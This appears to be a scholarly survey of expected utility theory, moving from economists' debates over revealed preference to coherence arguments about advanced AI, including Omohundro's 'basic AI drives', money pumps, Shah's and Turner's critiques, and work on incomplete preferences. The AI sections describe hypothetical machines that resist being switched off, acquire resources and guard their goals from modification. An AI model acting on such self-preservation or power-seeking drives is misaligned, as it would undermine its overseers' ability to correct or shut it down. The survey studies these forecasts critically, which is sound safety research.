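Okasha observes that philosophers typically regard utilities as psychologically real, while economists regard them as representations of preference. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defend an uncompromising version of the second view in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005). They argue that economic models are about choices, so only data on choices count as evidence for or against them. On this view, the experiments in which electric current shifted monkeys' choices between juices may be good neuroscience, but they could not show that an economist's utility function is wrong.

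The restriction has some merit. An economist predicting how a tax will affect coffee sales may not need to know which of the three drinks machines the customers resemble, at least while their tastes stay the same. *How mindless is standard economics really?* objects that economists do not follow the restriction themselves. It argues that standard economics has content that no general choice procedure could reveal, and that economists therefore rely on evidence other than choices.

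The philosopher Daniel Hausman holds that a preference is a total comparative evaluation, a person's judgement of which option is better, all relevant things considered. On this view, choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. If someone reaches for a cup of coffee thinking it is tea, an observer who ignores that belief will infer a preference for coffee. The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List also argue that preferences are mental states. Physicists accept electrons because their best theories require them, and Dietrich and List argue that economists should accept preferences for the same reason. They do not think this means economists should study the brain instead, because a mental state can explain behaviour without a description of the neurons involved.

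The philosopher Johanna Thoma has defended a form of revealed preference against these arguments. Thoma concedes that one must mention beliefs to describe a person's options, so the option in the example is "the cup that I believe holds tea". Once economists describe the options this way, a preference can still be just a disposition to choose one over another. Thoma also denies that the mental reading brings decision theory closer to everyday explanation. We usually explain why someone ordered tea by mentioning thirst or a dislike of coffee, rather than an overall judgement that ranks everything on the menu.

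Thoma's concession removes the mistake about the cup, but it means giving up the idea that observers can read preferences directly from behaviour. In *Preferences*, Guala argues that neither side describes what economists do. He regards preferences as dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have many different causes. The drinks machines fit this description because they have the same dispositions, produced by different causes.

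The dispute extends to the theories proposed as improvements on expected utility. In 2010 Nathan Berg and Gerd Gigerenzer accused behavioural economists of promising psychological realism but producing more as-if models. Someone who followed prospect theory would have to transform every payoff and probability before multiplying and adding, which is more work than calculating expected utility. Berg and Gigerenzer recommended heuristics, such as the priority heuristic, as descriptions of what people really do.

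Moscati replies that heuristic models are as-if models too, because their steps are too demanding for people to carry out, even unconsciously. He doesn't see this as a defect, since a model can be useful without describing a mechanism. His point about demanding steps is not fully convincing for the priority heuristic, which requires only a few easy comparisons between two simple gambles. The mouse-tracking data are better evidence that it is an as-if model, because they suggest that people often don't follow it even though they could. Its defenders can still keep it as a formula that predicts many choices, but they then have to defend it by its predictions, as Friedman and Savage defended their utility curve.

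## From the axioms to forecasts about advanced AI, 2007–2021

Economists had used expected utility to predict what people buy and to advise them on how to choose. In 2007 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro used it to forecast the behaviour of machines nobody had built yet. He argued that a machine able to rewrite its own program would look for flaws in its choices and correct them until its choices fitted a utility function.

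### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, admitted that the rational agent of economics is a poor model of human beings, but expected it to be "a much better description of AI's than it is of people". He asked what an agent loses by breaking the axioms instead of starting from them, because an AI system that developed in some complicated way has no obvious reason to obey a particular list of axioms.

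He called such a loss a vulnerability, meaning anything that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit by the agent's own standards. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel. If an agent has the corresponding flaw in its choices under uncertainty, a bookmaker can offer it bets that it will accept even though they lose it money however the roulette wheel spins.

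Omohundro also described a bird that saw its reflection in the bumper of his family's car, took it for a rival and attacked it for hours every day for a month. Evolution had removed only the flaws that had harmed the bird's ancestors, and they had never encountered car bumpers. A self-improving machine, he argued, would look for its vulnerabilities in advance, including in situations it had never faced. Once it had removed them all, it would have to behave as a rational economic agent.

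He then derived four "drives" that such a machine would have for almost any goal: efficiency, self-preservation, acquiring resources and creativity. Suppose a chess program's utility is the number of games it will win. It wins no games while it is switched off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off. More computers would help it win more games, so it has a reason to acquire them. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, added that almost all such systems would protect their utility functions from modification. A chess program can foresee that it would win fewer chess games if it were changed to value draughts instead. He described the drives as tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

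Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed the argument further. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, the philosopher Adam Bales later restated its central claim as a prediction about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs well at cognitive tasks in general. As he puts the argument, we should expect such systems "to behave as if maximising expected utility".

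| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| An agent whose preferences fit no utility function will accept some series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards | Worked examples for some of the axioms, with assumptions about how the agent trades |
| A capable enough agent, or whoever builds it, will find and remove such losses | A prediction about AI development |
| An advanced AI's preferences will fit a utility function | Follows from the claims about losses and their removal, together with the theorem |
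| For almost any utility function, survival and resources help | A claim about which utility functions are likely, and about the world |

### A pump that runs on pennies

Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gave a small example of these losses. Someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. No utility function fits these preferences, because the utility of onion would have to be greater than itself. Suppose this person has a mushroom slice and 100 pennies, and will pay a penny to swap their slice for one they prefer.

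| Trade | Slice afterwards | Pennies afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Mushroom | 100 |
| Pays a penny to swap mushroom for pineapple | Pineapple | 99 |
| Pays a penny to swap pineapple for onion | Onion | 98 |
| Pays a penny to swap onion for mushroom | Mushroom | 97 |

After 33 rounds the person has the same mushroom slice and one penny, and could have done better by keeping the slice. This is a money pump, a series of trades that the agent finds acceptable one at a time but that leaves it worse off by its own preferences. In Yudkowsky's version the person pays only for the swap for pineapple. The example doesn't show which of the three preferences is wrong, and ranking the toppings in any of the six possible orders would stop the pump.

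The money pump works only on someone who wants to keep their pennies, would pay at least a penny for each swap they prefer, and judges every swap on its own. Someone who remembers starting with mushroom could refuse the last swap, keep the onion slice and lose only two pennies. Someone who foresees the whole series might refuse to begin. Neither has to adopt a consistent ranking of toppings, so a person can avoid the pump without having transitive preferences.

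Yudkowsky also devised a money pump for people who choose as Allais's subjects did. Offered $1 million for certain or a 90% chance of $5 million, such a person takes the certain million. If a coin toss first decides whether they play, the options become a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million, and the person prefers the chance at $5 million. A switch determines which gamble they will play, and it starts at the $1 million option. Before the toss, they pay a penny to move the switch. If they win the toss, they face the original choice and pay another penny to move it back. If they lose, they get nothing and have lost a penny. Either way, they would have more money if they had left the switch alone.

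This person can also escape the money pump by moving the switch before the toss and leaving it there. They then pay one penny for the gamble they preferred at the start. The pump works only on someone who ignores their earlier plan when deciding after the toss. A defender of Allais can reject that way of deciding as well as the independence axiom.

A trader cannot exploit every violation of the axioms. The agent that puts avoiding death before any amount of money violates continuity, but every trade it accepts moves it up a single consistent ranking, so no series of trades can return it to where it started. Whether exploitation arguments support the completeness axiom is a separate dispute.

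In a footnote, Yudkowsky called his examples "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist" rather than theorems. For the real argument, he referred readers to the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. In Yudkowsky's summary, any rule for acting on observations either matches Bayesian updating from some starting probabilities or performs worse than a rule that does.

### From losses to a forecast

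In a March 2008 conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro said that according to the expected utility theorem "any agent must behave as if it maximizes the expected utility" of some function, and that otherwise it is open to exploitation. The first claim misstates the theorem, which covers only agents that satisfy the axioms, and many people do not. The second comes from the separate pump arguments. These show only that some agents would lose resources if they met certain offers, so the claim that advanced machines will not be such agents is a forecast.

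Yudkowsky defended the forecast in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an essay for the website Arbital. His example is an agent that pays $50 for each taxi ride in a circle between Berkeley, San Francisco and San Jose, and is $150 poorer when it gets back. The agent or its programmers may notice the missing $150 and correct the behaviour without recognising that the agent is irrational. A training process that rewards good results will also favour versions of the agent that stay where they are.

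He concluded that we should not expect to be able to point out in advance any large violation of the axioms in a highly optimised AI. Perfect coherence takes too much computation for any real machine, but if a violation is simple enough for a human to predict and harmful enough to the AI's goals to matter, the AI can find it too and remove it. This prediction is weaker than saying that the AI will satisfy the axioms, since an AI whose violations were too subtle for us to notice would also fit it.

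Yudkowsky listed several ways the forecast could fail. Some violations might not harm the agent, and some designs might face no pressure towards coherence. Somebody might make a system powerful by running fixed algorithms on enormous computers, and prevent it from modifying itself. There might even be a better decision theory that nobody has found. Yudkowsky gave a 75% probability that an AI powerful enough to affect humanity's survival will have gone through strong and general optimisation. He also advised against any safety method that would fail if advanced AI turned out not to be coherent. He was making an empirical prediction, and readers who remember only that "coherence theorems" imply expected-utility maximisation miss these caveats.

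### Whether the machine has the function

Even if the forecast is right and an advanced AI's preferences fit a utility function, that function need not be represented in the machine, as the three drinks machines illustrate. Omohundro regularly wrote as if it were. In the 2007 talk, he said that a rational economic agent "has to have a utility function which encodes its preferences", and that agents represent it separately from their beliefs. In the abstract of *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he wrote that self-improvement makes systems "converge on an architecture" that comes from von Neumann's work. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he described a drive in such systems "to represent their utility functions explicitly".

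Omohundro had an argument for this process claim that does not use the theorem. A machine about to rewrite its program has to make sure that its successor will pursue the same goals. If those goals are buried in a complicated algorithm, a small mistake could change them. He imagined an agent that loves books and ends up, after a mutation or a malicious suggestion, with the goal of burning them. To prevent this, the machine should write its goals down clearly and guard them.

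The drinks machines give this argument some support. A machine that stores three numbers can check a copy of itself by comparing those numbers, whereas the machine with the table has to compare every entry. But the argument is about engineering convenience. It assumes that the machine already has goals, that it can inspect and rewrite itself, and that an explicit function is the easiest way to preserve those goals. A machine could instead test each new version of itself on a large set of sample decisions, without ever writing a utility function.

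Yudkowsky was more careful on this point. He described a hospital administrator, Robert, who has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. Robert must behave as if a life had one consistent price, leaving aside options too large for the remaining budget. If he spent $1 million to save one life while turning down a chance to save another for $100,000, he could save more lives by moving the money. But if he accepts every option below $500,000 per life and rejects every option above $600,000, and no options fall in between, prices of $510,000 and $590,000 fit his decisions equally well. Yudkowsky concluded that his argument did not prove there was "some specific dollar value in Robert's head". Robert might find it taboo to price a life, and rearrange the budget until he could see no way of saving more people.

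Users of the forum LessWrong had noticed the same gap. In March 2017, chaosmage (2017) started a discussion there, *Could utility functions be for narrow AI only*, about whether general AI should have a utility function at all. The commenter Oscar_Cunningham wrote that by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem a general AI "has to have a utility function", even if its builders created it by accident. Lumifer replied that if the AI obeys the axioms, a function describing its preferences exists "somewhere in the rather vast space of mathematical functions". It does not follow that the AI has this function, knows it or can calculate it. Oscar_Cunningham answered that this was the intended meaning.

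### Shah's twitching robot

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that one can describe any behaviour as maximising expected utility. He was challenging the argument that, because the drives follow from how a utility maximiser behaves, the forecast should hold whether or not the machine contains a utility function.

The construction uses a policy, a rule that specifies what an agent does after every possible sequence of observations and actions. Call a complete sequence a history. For any policy π, define a utility function over histories by

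u(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one that π prescribes at that point, and u(h) = 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π gets a utility of 1 whatever it observes, so its expected utility is 1, the maximum. An agent that departs from π with probability q has an expected utility of only 1 − q. Shah's version uses the same idea but awards a point for each matching action rather than for the whole history.

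Suppose a robot twitches its arm left, right and left over three seconds, ignoring a sensor that reports each second whether someone is reaching for its plug. With two possible readings and two possible movements each second, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 histories. Only 8 of these fit the robot's policy of moving left, right and left, one for each sequence of sensor readings. If those 8 histories have utility 1 and the other 56 have utility 0, the robot maximises expected utility.

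Suppose that in the third second a person reaches out to unplug the robot, and that moving to the right would push the person's hand away. Under this utility function, pushing the hand away would reduce the robot's utility from 1 to 0, so the robot lets the person unplug it. A robot whose utility was the total number of twitches in its lifetime would push the hand away to go on twitching. Both robots maximise expected utility, but only the second has a drive towards self-preservation.

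Shah added an agent that always chooses the action whose name begins with "A", and one that follows a randomly generated list of instructions. He saw no particular way to exploit any of them. He answered the objection that none is intelligent by saying that such a machine could contain an excellent model of the world that had no effect on its actions. He agreed that nobody would build it. But expecting goal-directed AI for that reason relies on facts about the people who build AI, which the theorem does not include.

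Shah also argued that the danger, if it is real, should remain in a world without chance, where an AI can predict every consequence of its actions. In that world the axioms about lotteries are irrelevant, and the AI need only rank outcomes consistently. It would be surprising if a consistent ranking alone implied that the AI would seize resources. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, found Shah broadly right, but thought the issue was more complex than Shah had made it out to be.

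### What counts as an outcome

The construction is empty because a history records everything the agent did, so the utility function can copy the policy. It also undermines the money-pump argument, because a history in which someone trades mushroom for pineapple, then onion, then mushroom again is a different outcome from one in which they keep the original slice. They might value the round trip at more than the three pennies they pay for it, just as travellers often pay to go to Paris and then pay to come home without being considered incoherent. Defenders of the independence axiom similarly redefined outcomes when they counted disappointment as part of a prize, and in both cases the theory loses its predictions.

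Restricting what utility may depend on lets the theory rule out some behaviour. If only the final state counts, meaning the slice and the number of pennies in hand, and more pennies are better, then someone who starts with a mushroom slice and 100 pennies and ends with the same slice and 97 has done worse than they could have, whatever their other tastes. But neither the restriction nor the preference for pennies comes from the theorem. Even with the restriction, a person who is indifferent between all final states can do anything without contradiction. Shah saw no reason to assume that an AI's utility would depend only on states. He also thought such functions couldn't capture everything people care about. For instance, keeping a promise and breaking it can lead to the same final state.

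The restriction can matter even for a machine with a definite goal. Omohundro had warned that a chess robot would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, unless its designers were very careful. Chess programs have since become far stronger than any person without showing such resistance. They search for moves that lead to won positions on the board, and those positions don't include whether the machine is switched off. Omohundro was describing machines that model the world and themselves, so chess programs don't refute him, but their behaviour shows that the drives depend on which outcomes a system chooses among.

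In August 2021 the AI researcher Alex Turner made the contrast between states and histories precise. He had earlier proved theorems about settings in which most utility functions favour keeping options open. He defined "most" by taking any utility function, reassigning its values to the outcomes in every possible way, and counting the assignments for which a given action is best. Since the utility function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, the same proportions hold for preferences that satisfy the axioms.

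For example, a robot can either switch itself off or stay on and then go to the kitchen, the garage or the garden. There are 24 ways to assign the utilities 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these four final states. Switching off is best in the 6 assignments that give it a utility of 4, and staying on is best in the other 18. So with utilities over states, three quarters of the possible preferences favour staying on, because staying on can lead to more final states.

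Utility could instead depend on the robot's actions and observations. After its initial choice, the robot issues one of three commands. If it is off, the commands have no effect, but the history still records them. Each initial choice therefore leads to three histories, and the best of the six follows each initial choice equally often. Turner concluded that generic utility functions over histories of actions and observations imply no tendency to seek power. Learning that an agent satisfies the axioms over such histories gives us no evidence about what it will do, but in the settings his theorems cover, learning that it satisfies them over states is some evidence that it will try to stay on and keep its options open.

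This supports Shah's objection but also limits it. Coherence can be evidence of dangerous behaviour without implying it, provided that utility attaches to the right kind of outcome. But the count gives every assignment of utilities equal weight, and developers don't choose an AI's goals at random. A company that rewarded its robot for switching off on request would be selecting from the 6 assignments.

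### Grace's force and the effect of training

Katja Grace (2021), of the research project AI Impacts, replied to Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She accepted that any behaviour is consistent with maximising some utility function, but argued that coherence arguments can still help predict behaviour, because they can make some behaviours much more likely without ruling any out.

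Her main point was that an agent can look coherent from outside and be in conflict inside. For example, two couples might be sitting in parked cars, one enjoying a conversation and the other unable to agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. An observer sees two stationary cars, but should expect the quarrelling couple to reach a decision and drive off.

Grace applied this to an assistant program buying a gym membership for its user. The program accepts a basic membership at $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes at $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes, which were the reason for the upgrade. An observer could invent a utility function that fits these choices, perhaps one that rewards agreeing with salespeople. But if the program's internal motives are to save money and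 to get a good membership, it has a reason to change how it weighs the two.

She expected such changes to produce a less conflicted version of the same agent. An agent that sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen might settle on always trading twelve. It is unlikely to come to want one exact sequence of trades. It would also waste less and so pursue its aims more effectively. Such corrections would therefore tend to make agents more goal-directed, and would rarely produce anything like the twitching robot.

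Grace did not claim to know how strong this force is. Humans still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years. A companion page, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), lists the conditions under which the force can change an agent. The agent must be able to detect the flaw and alter its own preferences, the likely loss must be large enough to deserve attention, and the prospect of that loss must motivate the agent to reform. An agent with circular preferences might instead conclude that losing three pennies is fine, since it approved of every trade. According to the page, the force may often be too weak to matter.

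The reply is convincing for agents that have internal preferences of the kind Grace described. But it relies on the realist view that such preferences exist apart from behaviour, and she admitted that it is unclear what they would be in a machine. One critic noticed that she ended up defining them as a tendency to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which is close to what the argument was supposed to establish.

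Another reply concerns the training process rather than the agent's own motives. In a comment years after Shah's essay, Yudkowsky objected that the essay missed how the argument works in practice. Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. If the score depends on later outcomes, an agent that goes round in circles will score badly, and training will weaken the habit. An agent could in principle value the circles for their own sake, but such training would eliminate that preference too.

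This is a better reason to expect goal-directed AI than the theorem, and it answers Shah's objection by adding the missing premise that outcomes matter. Other commenters said explicitly that one must first argue that an AI will care about outcomes, and only then argue about what a competent agent that cares about them will do. Shah had never denied that people might build such agents, and he later came to think it more likely as reinforcement learning with large neural networks began to look more promising to him. His dispute with Yudkowsky was partly about what the original argument was. One reviewer took Yudkowsky to have claimed only that if an agent pursues goals, expected utility is the right way to model it.

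The premise about training also has limits. A score penalises going in circles only in situations that come up during training, just as evolution penalised only the mistakes that birds had a chance to make. The score also selects for behaviour, and experiments are needed to find out what training puts into a network to produce that behaviour. If developers score a system on its actions, such as whether it stops when told to, training will favour a system that stops.

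## The dispute over incomplete preferences, 2019–2026

The pizza buyer in Yudkowsky's example loses pennies because their preferences are circular. An agent can also violate the completeness axiom, by neither preferring one of two options nor being indifferent between them. Such an agent's preferences have no expected-utility representation. The forecast that advanced AI will behave like an expected-utility maximiser therefore requires a reason why an agent with incomplete preferences would lose out or change. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves had doubts about completeness, and since 2019 AI researchers and philosophers have argued over whether such a reason exists.

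### Gaps and indifference

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, describes a person who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If the person were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two ten-dollar pots would make them prefer that pot. But they may still have no preference, in which case they have a preferential gap between the egg and the album.

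A gap can show up in behaviour. Suppose the person swaps the egg for the album, and later refuses to swap the album for the egg plus a dollar. If their preferences have not changed, they were not indifferent, because an indifferent person would have taken the dollar. Gustafsson (2022) points out in *Money-Pump Arguments* that the distinction between gaps and indifference has practical content only because gaps are insensitive to small changes like this one. Relabelling all of an expected-utility maximiser's indifferences as gaps would not make it easier to exploit.

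Philosophers use such small improvements to argue that reasonable preferences can be incomplete. In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) worked out when such arguments reveal incompleteness. They concluded that the arguments need not reveal a problem for rational choice, and arguably reveal one only if the preferences are complete. The example of the egg and the album suggests why. An observer who insists on completeness has to record the person as indifferent between the album and the egg, and between the album and the egg plus a dollar, even though the person prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone. No single ranking allows all three. The conflict does not arise if the person simply doesn't rank the album against either egg option.

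An agent can have complete preferences without storing a ranking of every pair of options. Gustafsson compares a mind with complete preferences to a calculator, which uses a procedure to work out each sum instead of storing every answer.

### What the cited theorems prove

A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Writers on AI safety often appeal to "coherence theorems", according to which any agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy. Thornley examined the theorems they had cited and found that none proves this.

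The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, Savage's theorem and a related theorem by Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey all derive a representation from axioms about preference, without using dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that an agent can be led into bets that together guarantee a loss exactly when its degrees of belief break the rules of probability. But these arguments restrict only beliefs, as does a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox.

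Wald's complete class theorem, on which Yudkowsky had relied, comes closest, because it concerns dominated policies. However, it assumes that the agent can rank the results of its actions in each set of circumstances, so it covers only agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. Thornley found a similar omission in Omohundro's derivation, where Omohundro inferred a complete ranking from the absence of cycles.

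Thornley is right about these theorems. But the essay's title overstates its argument, because anyone can turn a money-pump argument into a theorem by listing its assumptions as premises. People still dispute whether those premises are true of advanced AI.

The older usage has survived. *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026) counts representation theorems about preferences as coherence theorems under a loose definition of the term, and Levine's survey for mathematicians, *Math for AI Safety* (2026), presents von Neumann and Morgenstern's result as the classical coherence theorem. Levine expects agents to satisfy its axioms because competition may select against agents that others can exploit. But Levine's example is an agent that pays to trade around a cycle in its preferences, and an agent with gaps in its preferences need not have any cycles.

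### Two swaps and a rule

The simplest money pump for incomplete preferences, which Thornley credits to the philosopher Ruth Chang, uses three options: the egg (A), the egg minus a dollar (A−), and the album (B). The agent prefers A to A− and has a preferential gap between B and each of the other two. It starts with A and knows it can swap A for B, and then B for A−.

The agent may swap A for B, since it does not prefer A to B, and then swap B for A−, since it does not prefer B to A−. If it makes both swaps, it ends up with A− when it could have kept A.

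Nothing forces the agent to do this. The pizza buyer preferred the new slice at every step, but this agent could keep A, or take B and stop, without acting against any preference. Gustafsson calls such a pump non-forcing and grants that it is a poor scheme for an exploiter, who may end up merely exchanging an album for an egg.

Thornley proposed a rule that removes even the possibility of loss: the agent never takes an option worse than one it has already turned down. After the first swap, the agent has turned down A. Since A− is worse than A, the rule forbids the second swap, and the agent keeps B. It loses nothing by its own standards, because it never preferred A− to B.

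The rule never requires the agent to take the worse of two options, but it may leave the agent with nothing it is allowed to take. Suppose the agent has turned down X, and its only options now are Y, which is worse than X, and Z, which is worse than Y. The rule forbids Y because the agent has turned down something better. By transitivity Z is also worse than X, so the rule forbids Z as well. Thornley deals with this by assuming that the agent knows what offers are coming and can predict its own later choices. Such an agent will not give up X to enter a situation where everything is worse than X.

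The rule also requires memory. Suppose two agents with the same preferences both hold the album and are offered the egg minus a dollar. The one that started with the album may accept, but the one that gave up the egg must refuse. If it forgets about the egg, it can end up losing the dollar. It doesn't need to remember its whole history. Anything worse than the egg minus a dollar is also worse than the egg, so an agent that has turned down both need only remember the egg. But an agent with many gaps in its preferences may have to remember many options, none of which it prefers to the others.

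Foresight matters less than memory in simple trading. An agent that can always keep what it has needs no foresight, because what it holds is never worse than anything it has turned down. But it does need foresight when options can disappear. Suppose that after the first swap someone takes the album away and offers the egg minus one dollar or the egg minus two. An agent that did not foresee this has lost at least a dollar. Thornley answers that we can blame such a loss on the agent's ignorance instead of its preferences. An agent with complete preferences can lose money in the same way.

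### Paying to avoid a choice

Gustafsson built a money pump that does force the loss, given a principle of caution. The agent again has no preference between the egg and the album, and making either one worse by a dollar or two does not create a preference.

| Stage | The agent can take | Or |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The egg minus a dollar | Go on to stage 2 |
| 2 | The egg minus two dollars | Go on to stage 3 |
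| 3 | The album | Go on to stage 4 |
| 4 | The egg | Take the album minus a dollar |

The principle is to stop if going on might leave you with something worse than you can have now and cannot leave you with anything better. The agent reasons backwards from stage 4, where it prefers neither the egg nor the album minus a dollar and so might take either. At stage 3, it would take the album, because going on might lead to the album minus a dollar and could not lead to anything better than the album. At stage 2, it would in effect be choosing between the egg minus two dollars and the album, and might again take either. At stage 1, going on might therefore lead to the egg minus two dollars and could not lead to anything better than the egg minus a dollar. So the agent takes the egg minus a dollar at once, although it could have had the egg for nothing by going on three times and choosing it at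 the end.

One objection is that the agent controls its later choices, so it could go on to stage 4 and take the egg. Gustafsson replies that the rationality of a choice depends only on the options the agent can still reach, a premise he calls decision-tree separability. On this premise, having passed up the album at stage 3 cannot make it irrational for the agent to take the album minus a dollar at stage 4.

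Thornley's rule violates separability because it makes choices depend on past refusals. An agent that follows the rule would not take the egg minus two dollars at stage 2, because it has already turned down the egg minus one dollar. It would not take the album minus a dollar at stage 4, because it has already turned down the album. Continuing past stage 1 can then lead only to the egg or the album, so caution gives the agent no reason to pay at stage 1.

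Separability has some appeal as a claim about rationality, since it seems odd to refuse something because of an option that no longer exists. But the agent has no preference against refusing, and refusing saves it a dollar. For a forecast about AI, whether the rule is rational matters less than whether a machine could follow it, and keeping a record of past offers is not difficult for a machine.

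The forecast also needs the premise that the situations in Gustafsson's money pumps are likely to arise. Gustafsson does not assume this, because he uses the pumps only to show that certain preferences are irrational. If nobody ever offers an AI system the four stages above, it loses nothing by being vulnerable to them, so there is no loss for training or its own reflection to correct. Bales, who restated the forecast in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, concluded that the argument from exploitation fails, though he thought the way it fails offers lessons about how to model advanced AI.

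If the argument for completeness fails, the arguments for the other axioms are affected too. Gustafsson lists completeness among the premises of his money pumps for transitivity, and Thornley notes that the money pumps for independence and continuity also depend on it. The argument against circular preferences doesn't assume completeness, so it would still hold.

### Several utility functions at once

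Preferences with gaps can still have a mathematical representation. In 1962 Robert Aumann, who considered completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, published a version of the expected-utility theorem without it. If an agent's preferences satisfy suitable forms of the other axioms, there is a utility function u such that

if p ≻ q, then Σ p(x)u(x) > Σ q(x)u(x).

If an agent with incomplete preferences prefers one lottery to another, the preferred lottery has the higher expected utility, but a lottery can also have higher expected utility without the agent preferring it. The preferences also narrow down the utility function much less than in the original theorem, since functions that are not positive affine transformations of each other can fit the same preferences.

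Later economists recovered an exact match by using a set of functions. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that, under similar axioms, there is a set of utility functions such that

p ≽ q exactly when Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x) for every u in the set.

The agent prefers one lottery to another when all its utility functions rank the first at least as high and some rank it higher. It has a gap when some functions rank the first higher and others rank the second higher. Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006) covers the case where the agent's probabilities must also be derived from its preferences. Without completeness, those preferences are represented by a convex set of expected utilities, meaning a set that contains every weighted average of its members.

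*Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by the AI researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell, gives an example with two functions. Wentworth and Lorell are choosing a pizza to share, and they describe their tastes as follows.

| Topping | Lorell's utility | Wentworth's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a single agent prefers one option to another only when the first has higher utility in both columns. It prefers pepperoni to mushroom, but has a preferential gap between anchovy and each of those two. A lottery with an 80% chance of sausage and a 20% chance of cheese has expected utility 3.2 in both columns, so the agent prefers it to anchovy. An even chance of mushroom or sausage has expected utility 2.5 in Lorell's column and 3 in Wentworth's, so the agent has a preferential gap between that lottery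 and anchovy.

Averaging the columns gives a function of the kind in Aumann's theorem, with 1.5 for mushroom, 2 for anchovy and 2.5 for pepperoni. It never reverses a preference the agent has, but it ranks anchovy above mushroom, where the agent has no preference. Giving three quarters of the weight to Wentworth's column reverses that ranking, with 1.75 for mushroom and 1.5 for anchovy. Anyone who took either average for the agent's utility function would predict a preference the agent lacks.

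An agent with gaps can still be sensitive to small gains. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes contains the egg and which the album, and someone then adds a dollar to the left box. However the coin landed, the agent has a gap between the contents of the two boxes, so one principle permits it not to prefer the left box. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reject that principle and argue that the agent must prefer the left box, because it offers the same chances of the egg and the album, plus a dollar either way. The representation by a set of functions supports them, since every function that increases with the extra dollar gives the left box a higher expected utility.

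Von Neumann and Morgenstern called completeness a question of fact, and economists can now test it with data on aggregate choices. In *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025) give each option an upper and a lower utility, so that a person may be unable to compare two options. They show how such data, together with a suitable outside variable called an instrument, can refute the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete. They apply their methods to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio.

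### The committee and its contract

Four years before the pizza essay, *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) gave a more concrete picture, treating each utility function as a member of a committee that makes a change only if no member objects. If there are finitely many options and the preferences contain no cycles, some committee always reproduces those preferences. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension of the preferences.

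When this committee lacks a preference, it keeps what it has. One member would veto giving up A for B, so the two swaps cannot exploit the committee. Wentworth's main example was a financial market, in which traders make a trade only if neither side expects to lose. Markets are hard to exploit, but a market as a whole may have no utility function, because its behaviour depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders.

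Wentworth also suggested that people are better described as committees than as single utility maximisers. He guessed that a complete scan of a human brain would be more likely to reveal several optimisers negotiating than just one. This is a claim about how people make decisions, and the representation does not support it, because the two columns of pizza utilities could equally describe an undivided agent with gaps in its preferences.

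In 2023 Wentworth wrote that his original argument had been wrong, because such a committee passes up gains. Suppose a coin toss decides whether he and Lorell start with a mushroom or an anchovy pizza. If they get mushroom, someone will offer to trade it for anchovy. If they get anchovy, someone will offer to trade it for pepperoni. They can plan to accept or decline each offer, so they have four possible plans.

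| Plan | Result, depending on the coin | Lorell's expected utility | Wentworth's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse either offer | Mushroom or anchovy | 2 | 1.5 |
| Accept either offer | Anchovy or pepperoni | 2.5 | 2 |
| Accept only anchovy | Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Accept only pepperoni | Mushroom or pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 |

If each has a veto, they refuse either offer, because Wentworth objects to anchovy and Lorell objects to giving it up. Both would do better if they accepted whichever offer came, so before the toss they have a reason to sign a contract in which each gives up one veto.

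If the two starting points are not equally likely, the contract may need a random element. Suppose there is a 75% chance that they start with anchovy. If both give up their vetoes completely, Lorell's expected utility falls from 2.5 to 2.25. If Lorell instead gives up his veto with probability one third, the chance of anchovy stays at 75%, and the remaining 25% changes from mushroom to pepperoni, which both prefer.

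Wentworth and Lorell argued that a contract of this sort is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has a gap between each of them and some third option. They showed that if no such trio exists, a utility function represents the agent's preferences between the options. They concluded that agents with incomplete preferences have an incentive to commit or modify themselves until their preferences are complete. They also challenged economists, arguing that if no single utility function describes a market, somebody should be able to make money by arranging the missing contracts.

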